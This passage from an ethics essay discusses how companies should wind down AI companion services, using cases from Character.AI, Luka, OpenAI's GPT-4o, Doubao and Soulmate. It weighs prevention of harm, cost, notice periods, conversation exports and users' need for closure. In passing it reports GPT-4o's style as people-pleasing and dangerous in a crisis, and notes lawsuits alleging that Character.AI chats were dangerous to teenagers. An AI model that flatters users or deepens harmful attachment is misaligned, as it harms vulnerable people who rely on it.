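If the product is very dangerous, the company should shut it down at once and focus on helping people afterwards. If it is moderately dangerous, a short wind-down works best. The company can take longer if it first makes the product safer, as in the last row, for example by ending romantic role play and late-night use. Nobody knows the real figures for Character.AI, but its 27 days with a daily limit look reasonable if the limit made the chats safer, and too long if the chats stayed as dangerous as the lawsuits alleged.

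Character.AI was under pressure from lawsuits and regulators, so it probably imposed the ban partly to protect itself. That is a reason to look closely at how it treated the teenagers, but it doesn't show that the ban was wrong.

Preventing harm is a weaker reason for sudden withdrawal when a company applies it beyond the users at risk. The Italian regulator was worried about children, and stricter age checks addressed that worry more directly. Luka also removed the feature for adults in every country, including people who had paid $299.99 for a lifetime subscription. It may have had other reasons, but harm to minors doesn't explain why verified adults had to lose the feature without notice.

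GPT-4o is harder to classify. The Decoder describes its style as complacent and people-pleasing, which can be dangerous in a crisis. OpenAI should not have restored the model to paying customers if it thought the model was harmful, and it had no protective reason to leave free users without it if it thought the model was safe. Most likely, OpenAI withdrew the model because running old models costs money, and restored it to subscribers because they complained and could cancel. Those are legitimate business reasons, but they mean the company owes users the longer notice that goes with a planned ending.

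Ending a service may also fail to end the harm. A Doubao user surnamed Chen had built a companion modelled on her former boyfriend and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. Sixth Tone reports that the chatting became an addiction that kept her clinging to the past. If continued service was harming anyone, it was harming her, but when Doubao ended the feature, she paid another platform to make her a new companion. Help with giving up the companion during those three months might have done her more good than help with moving it to another platform.

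### Cost and deeper attachment

These duties cost money, and OpenAI argues that retiring old models lets it improve the ones most people use, which is a fair reason not to keep every model forever. A small company might also decide not to offer companions if it had to pay for shutting them down properly, and some lonely people would lose a product that helps them. But most of the duties are cheap. Telling people a month ahead costs almost nothing, and a company that already stores a conversation can let the user download it. The expensive duties are keeping an old model running and holding a reserve, and the law could require those only of companies that sell lasting relationships.

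The more serious objection is that a careful ending may strengthen the attachment that makes endings hurt. An export helps people rebuild the companion instead of grieving for it, and a promise that they can return to it encourages them to wait. Li, a student in Kunming, lost a Doubao companion called Scaramouche, with whom she had been talking for more than five hours a day. On their last day she told it, "I will find you again", and she then tried to do so on one platform after another. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists both the lack of a natural endpoint and vulnerability to closure as potentially harmful traits of these products, so a companion may be bad for people whether it never ends or ends abruptly.

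A company can promise to end a service decently without promising to keep a companion running indefinitely, and it can explain this when someone signs up, as a good counsellor explains the limit on sessions. The research that the forum post summarises recommends a deliberate farewell and help turning to new activities and relationships. It also reports that people generally found more closure when they had ended the relationship themselves, and a closing period gives them the chance to do that before the app shuts down. One Soulmate user, called Coyote, asked her companion, Allur, whether she should recreate it on another app, and it told her not to. The day before the app closed, she held her own ritual to mourn Allur.
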